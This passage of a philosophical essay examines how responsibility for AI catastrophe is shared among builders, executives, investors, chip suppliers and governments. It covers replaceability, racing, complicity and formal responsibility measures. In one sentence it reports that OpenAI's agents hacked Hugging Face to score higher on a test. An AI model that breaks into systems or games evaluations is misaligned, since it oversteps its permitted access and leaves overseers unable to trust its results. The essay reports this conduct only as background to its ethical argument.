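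It may also be unfair to take a job that others have turned down for everyone's sake. According to the Pomona College class notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover contrasts someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with someone who does not vote, which burdens nobody. An objection in the notes is that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when nobody bears an extra burden. If hundreds of researchers refused frontier jobs to limit the danger, D would be taking advantage of their restraint by accepting one.

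### What replaceability can excuse

Suppose D really is replaceable, so D's resignation would make no one safer. D's work could still be impermissible, and D could still be to blame for it. A contract killer is still a murderer even if his employer has a second killer waiting outside. Frankfurt's Jones likewise seems responsible for what he does, although Black would have made him do it if he had chosen otherwise. If only results make acts right or wrong, it is hard to explain what the first killer did wrong, and most of us would take that as a reason to doubt that theory.

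Unlike a killer, D intends nobody's death, and D's contribution is a small part of a lawful enterprise that may do a great deal of good. Whether D acts wrongly therefore depends on more than whether D is replaceable. Replaceability directly affects how much D could achieve by stopping.

For C, that change can justify taking the job. If the next candidate would do the job less safely, C makes everyone safer by taking it, and takes it for that reason. D may also be better than the next candidate, but that is not why D took the job. If D would resign if nobody could replace D, then D cares more about other people than the salary suggests, and deserves somewhat less blame. If D would still stay for the money, D is using replaceability only as an excuse.

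### Whether the technology is inevitable

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest version of the argument. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that AI able to do entire jobs without human help is certain to come, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

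The first argument is that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Societies that had no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farms, a professional army and officials who collected taxes, much as in Spain.

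This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that societies cannot hold a technology back, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone. *human agency at stake*, a critical reply, accepts that people do not choose the order in which they discover technologies. They could still have some choice about what to do with a discovery, and when.

Barnett and colleagues discuss attempts to control technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. They say American nuclear power declined because coal and gas do the same job, and they think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI because nothing else can replace them. Human cloning is the hardest case for them. They answer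 that clones would take decades to give any country an advantage, so we can learn little from the absence of cloning after one generation.

Their claim therefore applies only to technologies that offer large, quick advantages and have no good substitute. A clear case of countries giving up such a technology would count against it, and nuclear weapons come closer to being one than Barnett and colleagues allow. More than 80 years after the first test, only nine countries have them, many others that could have built them chose not to, and South Africa built several and dismantled them. In a rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute questions whether AI has no substitute. It wants developers to build a transformative AI that keeps people in control, just as others developed renewable energy to replace fossil fuels.

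Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that the technology will come eventually, builders still affect when it comes and how safe it is. Similarly, a murderer is not excused because the victim would have died eventually. Many opponents of Barnett and colleagues want to delay the technology, which Barnett and colleagues concede may be possible. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence but proposes postponing it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

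Barnett and colleagues also say that hastening full automation is desirable because it could bring cures sooner. They end by inviting software engineers to join their company and help "accelerate the inevitable". If the engineers who accept can take credit for cures that arrive early, they are also responsible for any harm from leaving society less time to prepare.

### Another company would take the lead

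An executive who says a rival would take the lead assumes that the rival is close behind, unwilling to stop and no more careful. There is good evidence that rivals are close. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Dario Amodei's estimate that American AI companies usually trail one another by a few months at most, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic alone shut down, other companies would probably keep developing more capable models.

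But leading companies are partly responsible for how close their rivals are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American work. One way they learn is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one. They also copy techniques that American developers have already shown to work, and buy training data after its price has fallen.

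American companies cannot assume that Chinese AI would progress as fast without them. If they held each new model back for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down with less risk to its lead than many people assume. This suggests that Scher and colleagues may have been too pessimistic in estimating that a Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American halt, though a long enough halt would still give up the lead.

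Racing can also make the danger worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States could race and lose, that a race could start a war, and that it could lead both sides to neglect safety until people lose control of AI. A country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall et al. do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so Americans who justify haste by claiming otherwise could help make the claim true.

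The physicists of the Manhattan Project had a better excuse than AI developers do, since they were at war with the rival they feared. Yet Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. Allied investigators had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, but almost all the physicists kept working. A builder who justifies the work by pointing to a rival has to keep checking the rival's progress, and decide in advance what to do if the rival is far behind.

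### The fullest defence of a worried builder

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the most thorough case for someone in C's position. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character and values of its AI model, Claude. In a long essay about the move, he conceded most of what a critic of Anthropic would say.

He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He thought Anthropic might play an important part in this, and that everyone who works there should face that possibility. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The most promising plan he knows of depends either on luck or on using weaker AI systems to solve the problem very fast, when people may be unable to check those systems' work.

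Carlsmith also denied that benefits such as medical cures and economic growth currently justify the risk. He thought that even people who cared only about their own lives would probably do better to wait a few years for safety research to advance. He saw only one viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, that someone else might build it anyway. He added that people can abuse this justification, for example when they just want to be involved.

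He then separated whether Anthropic does more good than harm from whether he should work there. He tentatively thought it does more good. It can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, publish what it learns, support regulation and set an example, and he judged that this outweighs its part in speeding up the race. He felt worse about the state of AI when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he noted that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He was also wary of relying on the company to do good things that would cripple it commercially.

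Carlsmith thinks a particular job at Anthropic could be right even if the company does more harm than good. Joining a harmful institution is normally harmful because new employees usually add to what it already does, but some jobs have a different effect. A doctor in a cruel regime's prison may save many prisoners, though the doctor may also make the prison look more respectable than it is. Carlsmith acknowledged a similar danger, that people would take his move as a sign that Anthropic deserved more trust than it does.

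This distinction helps C, whose job is to reduce the danger, but not D, whose ordinary engineering adds to the company's main effort.

One critic wrote that the essay reads like a full justification for not taking the job, and accused Carlsmith of straining to defend a decision he knew was wrong. Another reader answered that Carlsmith might weigh the arguments differently. The second reader is right that conceding an objection's force does not make someone insincere. But the first critic also suggested that Carlsmith could do more good outside the company, by working for an international treaty that would restrain every developer.

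Carlsmith had considered such work in general. He supports a global halt of the right kind and thinks that people inside AI companies can promote one, for example by sharing evidence of danger. But he chose not to explain how he had compared the Anthropic job with his own alternatives. That leaves a gap in the defence, because even if he would do the job better than the next candidate, there might be a better use of his time.

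Other readers asked when Anthropic should leave the race. Carlsmith thought that time might come, and wished he were more confident that the company would then leave. Someone quoted Holden Karnofsky's personal opinion that a company unsure whether its AI was dangerous should first ask what a pause would achieve. A pause might prompt regulation, or it might only bring ridicule while other companies carried on. The question is sensible, but a company that asks it will always find it easier to stay in the race, because nobody can know beforehand how the world would react.

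Carlsmith also planned to accept shares in Anthropic, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and his family. He admitted that this could distort his judgment. Real builders often have some of C's reasons and some of D's, and the money gives C a reason to overestimate how recklessly others would behave.

### Whether the others would stop too

Carlsmith considered the objection that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all do worse if they all race than if none do. Some philosophers think that people in a prisoner's dilemma should make the choice they want everyone who reasons like them to make, because similar reasoners will probably make similar choices. On that view, Anthropic should stop racing.

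Carlsmith answered that some competitors say they will continue regardless of what others do. Their choices do not depend on Anthropic's, so they would not stop just because Anthropic did. He is right about such competitors, but his answer does not apply to those who would prefer to slow down and are waiting for someone else to go first.

A company that cares only about safety may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it thinks it is more careful than its one rival and estimates the chance of catastrophe as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

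| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 5% | 20% |
| Company races | 10% | 15% |

This company should race if the rival races, because a 15% risk is better than a 20% risk, and stop if the rival stops. If it is unsure what the rival will do, racing is safer only if the rival is more likely to race than to stop. So a company that races for safety should be eager to find out whether its rivals would stop, and willing to let them check that it has stopped too. A company that would race even against a rival that had stopped must want something else, such as profit.

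By 2026 several rivals said they wanted to slow down. In July, after a group of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face to score higher on a test, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

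That September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called building AI too fast "reckless" and proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if the others did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with their governments' help. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support.

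These statements are not binding, but they make it harder for any of these companies to say that the others would never stop. Governments were a greater obstacle. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Still, Amodei later praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

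Countries could check whether others were keeping an agreement instead of relying on trust. Scher and colleagues point out that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which governments could locate and inspectors could monitor. They think an agreement between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up, but that the two together could persuade or pressure most others to join. They admit that the political will does not yet exist, and that progress in AI could make an agreement harder to check.

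### How much a company can slow things down alone

In June 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, as Quartz (2026) reported. A developer can still slow its own work, as Anthropic did slightly in November when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

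Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

Lifland also estimated the effect of waiting before using each new model to help develop the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The estimates below are very uncertain medians, and they assume developers keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

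| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay would be short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. None of these measures would provide the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

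Even a few days' delay could matter if C is right about the stakes. Suppose that a year of safety research would lower the risk of extinction from 15% to 13.5%. A delay of two and a half days would then lower it by about 0.01 percentage points, preventing roughly 800,000 expected deaths. But this assumes that the whole field waits. If rivals keep going and catch up, most of the benefit disappears, which is a good argument for seeking agreed restraint rather than making no attempt.

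Restraint may also cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week postponement, according to WPXI. One day's trading proves little, since investors may have been reacting to other news, but they did not treat the delay as a disaster.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. His main defence of Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which other companies copy responsible practices because those practices attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. If even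 the best company's safety is woefully inadequate, as Zvi believes, the safety improvements don't justify the faster race.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He thereby gives up the simplest form of the replaceability argument, because rivals might well carry on. His justification therefore depends on his belief that safe AI is possible, so critics can fairly ask what evidence would change his mind.

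Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, the project would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. So even some of the strongest advocates of a pause accept that what a rival would do can justify building, but only after a serious attempt to get both sides to stop.

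### Responsibility in a non-ideal world

Anthropic makes a similar argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out the values it wants the model to have. The company describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier. It concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It also says that it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless of these conditions.

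Anthropic is right not to treat bad conditions as an excuse. Aristotle discussed a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm. The storm may fully justify something nobody would do in good weather, but the captain still makes the decision and owes the cargo's owners an explanation. Likewise, if a competitor's recklessness justifies what Anthropic does, Anthropic still has to explain why this was the best available response and what it did to make a better one possible.

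Anthropic cites competition in its defence, but it helps create that competition because it is one of the companies its rivals are trying to beat. This defence becomes weaker the more Anthropic contributes to the competition.

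## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

Anthropic helps create the competition it cites in its defence, but so do its rivals, its investors and the companies that sell it chips. Inside each developer, thousands of people write code, prepare data, run tests, sign contracts and recruit. If their work ended in catastrophe, almost all of them could truthfully say that their part was small and that someone else made the important decisions.

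The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) extended the idea to oil spills, bank failures and other disasters that large organizations cause. If we blame a few individuals, we may punish people who could not have prevented the disaster, or let a leader "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. But we treat careless and careful employees alike if we blame only the organization.

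Thompson thinks we can still hold many individuals responsible if we stop accepting weak excuses. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, his failure can still be one of the most important causes. He need not have foreseen which crew would skip which safety check if he should have known that crews tend to cut corners when their bosses reward speed. An AI executive who rewards early releases can likewise foresee that safety testers will tend to cut corners.

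Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm an organization does can be far greater than its members' individual faults combined. Braham and van Hees distinguish two ways this can happen. In a responsibility void, nobody is responsible for the outcome, although people's combined actions produced it. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. If an AI company's model contributed to a disaster, one team might be responsible for securing the model poorly, another for testing it badly, and a manager for setting the deadline that rushed them both, but none of them would be responsible for the whole disaster.

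### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

Michael Zimmerman rejected the idea that responsibility is divided like a pie, so that if a thousand people cause a disaster, each bears a thousandth of the responsibility. If responsibility were divided this way, a murderer could halve his guilt by recruiting an accomplice, and an AI company could reduce each engineer's guilt by hiring more engineers.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, showed that the same idea gives bad advice about doing good. A hundred miners are trapped underground as the water rises, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four others are already on their way. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share of the lives saved, you get credit for 20 lives by joining the other four and only ten by going elsewhere.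 But the four can save the miners without you, and the ten people will die if you join them.

In another of Parfit's cases, a hundred miners will die unless you and the only three other available rescuers all help, but you could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your equal share of the miners would be 25 lives, which seems to favour going elsewhere, but then 50 more people would die. Parfit concluded that we should compare what happens if a person acts with what happens if they do not. By that comparison, each of the four rescuers saves all hundred miners, with the others' help. The credit adds up to 400 lives, which is not a problem because we are not dividing the miners among the rescuers.

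This way of counting is right for an engineer who wants to know how much their own work endangers people, but it seems to excuse some wrongdoers. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. On his account, the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. It has to be the smallest group because the victim would also have lived if both shooters and an uninvolved bystander had all acted differently, and the bystander should not be counted among those who harmed him.

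But there may be no single smallest group. If five people stand on a platform that needs only four, any two of them could have stopped the rescue by staying away. A company that employs more engineers than it needs is in much the same position. Parfit saw that such cases required a further principle.

Parfit (1988) later changed his mind about more than that, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. We can condemn the two shooters on the simpler ground that each, as far as he could tell, made the man's death more likely, since neither could be certain the other would fire and hit. Similarly, an AI company that launches a dangerous system cannot be certain that its rivals will launch theirs.

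People also go wrong by treating very small chances as zero. Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail catastrophically on a given day. A reactor has many components, so there would soon be a catastrophe. If a thousand AI researchers each added a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and each ignored it, together they would add about 0.1%, which is A's estimate of the total risk.

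### Measuring each contributor's responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a numerical measure. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the ordinary test for causes, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the act. That test fails in an 11–0 vote, because no single voter could have changed the result. So they ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on one person. If the smallest number of changes is k, that person's degree of responsibility is

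1 / (k + 1)

In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before a given voter's vote would decide the result. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. The table applies the same rule to simplified AI cases.

| Case | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
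|---|---|---|
| Voter on the winning side, 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Voter on the winning side, 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| One of five companies whose systems could each cause the catastrophe alone | 4 | 1/5 |
| One of five companies whose systems could cause it only together | 0 | 1 |
| One of 1,000 engineers at a company that needs only 900 | 100 | 1/101 |

The total responsibility under this measure is not fixed either. Six voters who win 6–5 have a total of 6, while 11 who win 11–0 have a total of less than 2. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

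As a guide to blame, though, the measure gives odd results. A company whose system could kill everyone unaided scores 1/5 if four others are equally dangerous and 1/10 if nine are, so its rivals' recklessness lowers its score even though its own conduct is the same. A company whose system would be harmless without the other four scores 1. Chockler and Halpern say "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The measure reflects how close someone came to being able to prevent the outcome alone, which matters when we want to know who could have stopped it.

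It can also treat unequal contributors as equals. Imagine that a large company could cause a catastrophe by itself, two small ones could cause it only together, and all three go ahead. Each scores 1/2. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) proposes using the Shapley value instead, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. We imagine the companies withdrawing one at a time, in every possible order, and each company's share is the fraction of orders in which its withdrawal averts the catastrophe. The large company then gets 2/3 and the small ones get 1/6 each. These shares seem fairer, but they always add up to 1, which makes them less suitable for dividing blame than for dividing a fixed sum such as a bill.

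Any such number also depends on how we describe the situation, even when the contributor's work stays the same. The engineer in the table scores 1/101 if their company is the only dangerous one. If four rivals could each cause the same catastrophe, and we count stopping a rival as one change, the score falls to 1/105. If we instead count the 101 resignations needed to stop each rival, it falls to 1/505.

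### Blame and the builder's beliefs

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before they acted. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have it, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

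To apply this to AI, suppose A, B and D each run one of five companies, and either all five companies' systems would cause a catastrophe or none would. D puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, so D's degree of blame is 0.15 × 1/5, or 0.03. A puts it at 0.1%, so A's is 0.001 × 1/5, or 0.0002. B has never considered the possibility, so B's is 0.

These scores reward complacency, because an executive who stopped reading about the danger and came to believe there was none could lower the score to zero without making any system safer. Chockler and Halpern recognize this problem in a medical example. A doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 if it is based on what the doctor believed. But the danger is well documented, and a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it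 and checked the patient's blood pressure, in which case the degree of blame is high.

The same correction works for builders. If a careful inquiry would have led any reasonable person to estimate the risk at 3% or more, A and B both score at least 0.006, which is 30 times A's original score. If a reasonable person could have estimated 0.1% after such an inquiry, A keeps the lower score, provided A's own inquiry was careful.

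It makes more sense to judge each builder by the risk they believed they were taking or the risk they ought to have seen, whichever is higher, than to use the corrected beliefs for everyone. If 3% was the right estimate, correcting D's belief would lower D's score from 0.03 to 0.006, even though D went ahead believing that the risk was five times as high. Under the higher-risk rule, D is answerable for recklessness and B for negligence.

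The measure still leaves out much of what matters to blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately ignore people's intentions and the alternatives they had, and say that judging whether Truman acted wrongly in using the atomic bomb requires knowing both. Someone who launches a dangerous system to prevent a worse one gets the same score as someone who launches it for money.

### When helping makes a person complicit

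Most people at an AI company never decide whether to launch anything. If they are to blame for a launch, it is probably because they are complicit, meaning that they knowingly contributed to a wrong that others committed. So if the benefits of a launch in fact justify the risk, the company's cooks and accountants are not complicit, because there was no wrong for them to contribute to.

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the deaths, because each intended to do his part in a joint attack on the city.

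Kutz's argument is harder to apply to AI because people at frontier developers do not intend to kill anyone. They do intend to build extremely capable AI together, so if doing that wrongly endangers people, the argument is a reason to hold them accountable even if the project would have succeeded without any one of them. It applies less clearly to a chip supplier that has no interest in what its customers build.

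Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, think knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough to make a person complicit, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose or join a common plan. Their 2017 summary of the book, also called *On complicity and compromise*, distinguishes accomplices from people who commit a wrong together, each of whom is fully responsible for it. By that standard, the executives who approve a reckless launch and the engineers who carry it out could be committing a wrong together, while the supplier would be an accomplice.

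According to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they express an accomplice's blame as

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R measures how freely and knowingly the person acted, B how bad the main wrong is, C how much the person contributed, and S how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. If robbers force a bank teller to help them, R is zero and so is the teller's blame. R is high for D, who took the job freely and knows what it contributes to. S is zero because D does not want a catastrophe, but D still has some blame under the first half of the formula. The formula works best as a list of questions, since nobody has units for measuring how bad a wrong is.

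An important part of C is what Lepora and Goodin call centrality, which is the proportion of the possible ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the person's act is essential. Suppose D's 15% is spread across many possible routes to catastrophe. If a chip supplier is essential on routes that add up to 12 percentage points, its centrality is 80%. An engineer who is essential on routes that add up to 0.03 points has a centrality of 0.2%.

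In English law, an accomplice's guilt does not depend on how central their contribution was. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman 2021) quotes an 1861 act under which anyone who aids or abets a serious crime is liable to the same punishment as the main offender. Courts may need such a simple rule. In moral judgment we can allow for degrees, and we would need to, because otherwise an AI company's receptionist would be as guilty as its chief executive.

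### Can a company itself be to blame?

People often say that OpenAI or Anthropic is responsible for something. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such claims can be literally true. On their account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. They think a well-organized company can meet all three conditions.

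A company can reach a decision that most of its leaders reject. Suppose an AI company's policy is to release a system if it has passed its safety tests and is secure against theft, and three directors disagree about whether it meets these conditions.

| | Passed its safety tests? | Secure against theft? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
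| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition and then applies its policy, it releases the system, although two of the three directors think it should not. Those two directors could each say afterwards that the decision was not theirs, and List and Pettit would attribute it to the company.

Pettit has also discussed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left port with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found failings throughout the company, and ferries had sailed with their doors open before. But the prosecution of senior staff collapsed, partly because communication inside the company was so poor that nobody could prove the senior staff knew about the earlier incidents.

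This is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but individuals can be responsible too, since someone allowed the ferry company to become so disorganized. Thompson recommends asking who designed an organization's procedures, and who could have corrected them once the faults were visible. He also wants organizations to appoint specific people to watch for such faults, so that everyone knows in advance who will answer for them. It is difficult to find overseers who are both independent and well informed, because insiders know the most and are the least independent. At an AI company, the people who best understand a model's dangers usually own shares in the company.

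Thompson criticizes the 9/11 Commission for choosing not to blame individuals. One of its chairs later explained that naming people would have "blown the commission apart". That may have been true, but Thompson thinks a report that ignores individuals gives future officials poor guidance. An inquiry into an AI accident would face similar pressure to blame "the culture" instead of specific people.

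### What raises or lowers each contributor's responsibility

Executives usually bear the most responsibility at a company because they choose what to train and when to release it, see the test results, and set everyone else's incentives. An executive who argued against a launch and lost the vote is less to blame for it than one who pushed it through. But an executive who says that investors left no choice usually had other options, even if they were unpleasant.

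Capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more powerful, differ widely in how much responsibility they bear. One who invents a training method that every developer copies may affect the risk more than most executives do, while one who maintains a small part of the software may hardly affect it. A researcher's share of responsibility is larger if they have rare skills, hold a senior position, know about the danger, or publish a method that makes dangerous systems easier to build.

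Researchers can be responsible for uses of their work that they did not intend. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that AI developers are responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen. They mention that the defence contractor Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that used a language model from EleutherAI, a group that publishes its models openly. There is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war, but someone was likely to use such a flexible tool that way. Trusilo and Danks think developers can reduce their responsibility by testing systems from many perspectives, putting a hidden identifying mark in a model's internal numbers, and monitoring how people use it. The mark would help to trace a stolen model, but it would not help anyone regain control of a model that had escaped.

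Safety researchers like C may not contribute to the harm at all if their work lowers the overall risk. Their share of responsibility rises if their work mainly makes a dangerous product easier to sell, or if they give the company an unearned reputation for caution. It would be unfair to hold C responsible for everything the company does merely because C works there, but C ought to keep checking which of these effects is largest.

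Support staff, such as cooks, cleaners and accountants, contribute only indirectly to building the AI and do much the same work as they would at a bank or a hospital. Few of them can judge the technical arguments about its risks. A recruiter who persuades brilliant researchers to leave safer work contributes much more, as does a lobbyist who defeats a safety law.

An investor's responsibility depends partly on what their money enables. A fund that gives a start-up a billion dollars to buy computing power may be essential to what the start-up builds, especially if other funds refused to invest. Someone who buys a few existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner and gives the company nothing directly. Investors are also more responsible if they demand faster growth, and less so if they vote for more caution.

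Suppliers of advanced chips may be the most central contributors outside the AI companies. Frontier developers need these chips, and very few companies can design or manufacture them. A supplier filling a small order could reasonably say that its chips also serve hospitals and weather forecasters, and that it cannot see how customers use them. That excuse is much weaker for a supplier that helps a frontier developer plan an enormous data centre, or that campaigns against rules that would let governments monitor how companies use its chips.

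Governments build few of these systems, but they can stop people from building them. If all five dangerous companies were in one country whose government could have stopped them, that government would have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, and each company 1/5. If the companies were in two countries, each government could have prevented the catastrophe only if the other had acted too, so each would score 1/2. Officials, unlike private investors, also have a duty to protect the public. Their best excuse is that they lacked reliable information, but it fails if they refused to require companies to disclose that information.

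Users contribute money and data, but one subscription is a tiny part of a developer's income, and most subscribers want help with their work and know little about what the company does with its profits. A business that spends millions of dollars on AI has more influence and can ask harder questions before it signs a contract.

A single voter has very little power too, but Parfit warned against concluding that a vote is worthless. He cited an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a presidential election. Suppose one candidate's policies would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which would save 800,000 lives on average. Every 125 votes for that candidate would then save one life on average. That is a good reason to spend an hour voting, but few people can tell which candidate would lower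 the risk, so it gives little reason to blame those who voted the other way.

### Whom experts hold responsible

The best evidence of what specialists think about this comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, who answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

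The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". The researchers told them to consider whether an actor ought to take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how far it causes the harm.

Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI had ratings of only 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that ordinary people lack "both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks. The researchers warn that when many people share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others, so they want developers and governments to keep the main responsibility.

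Companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data received comparatively low ratings, which seems to conflict with the central role of chip suppliers. But the study grouped all these suppliers together, and a company that sells data has much less control over frontier AI than one that sells scarce chips. The 24 risks also included discrimination and fraud, where chips matter less than for superintelligence.

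The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. They rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. Because each rating combined duty, ability and causal influence, we cannot tell whether a high score for governments means they cause the danger or ought to prevent it. The researchers also note that disagreement about responsibility is largely moral, so more data would not settle it.

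The experts in the study rated how responsible different kinds of organization are for dealing with the risks, not how much blame they deserve. An expert who gives developers a 5 could still think that A is blameless. The ratings are more useful for deciding whom to regulate than for deciding whether to resent a particular engineer.

### How civil liability divides the cost

Courts that award compensation do have a fixed sum to divide, because the victim's loss has a price. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under joint and several liability, a traditional rule in American law, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. The rule protects the victim and leaves Suzy to pursue Billy for his share.

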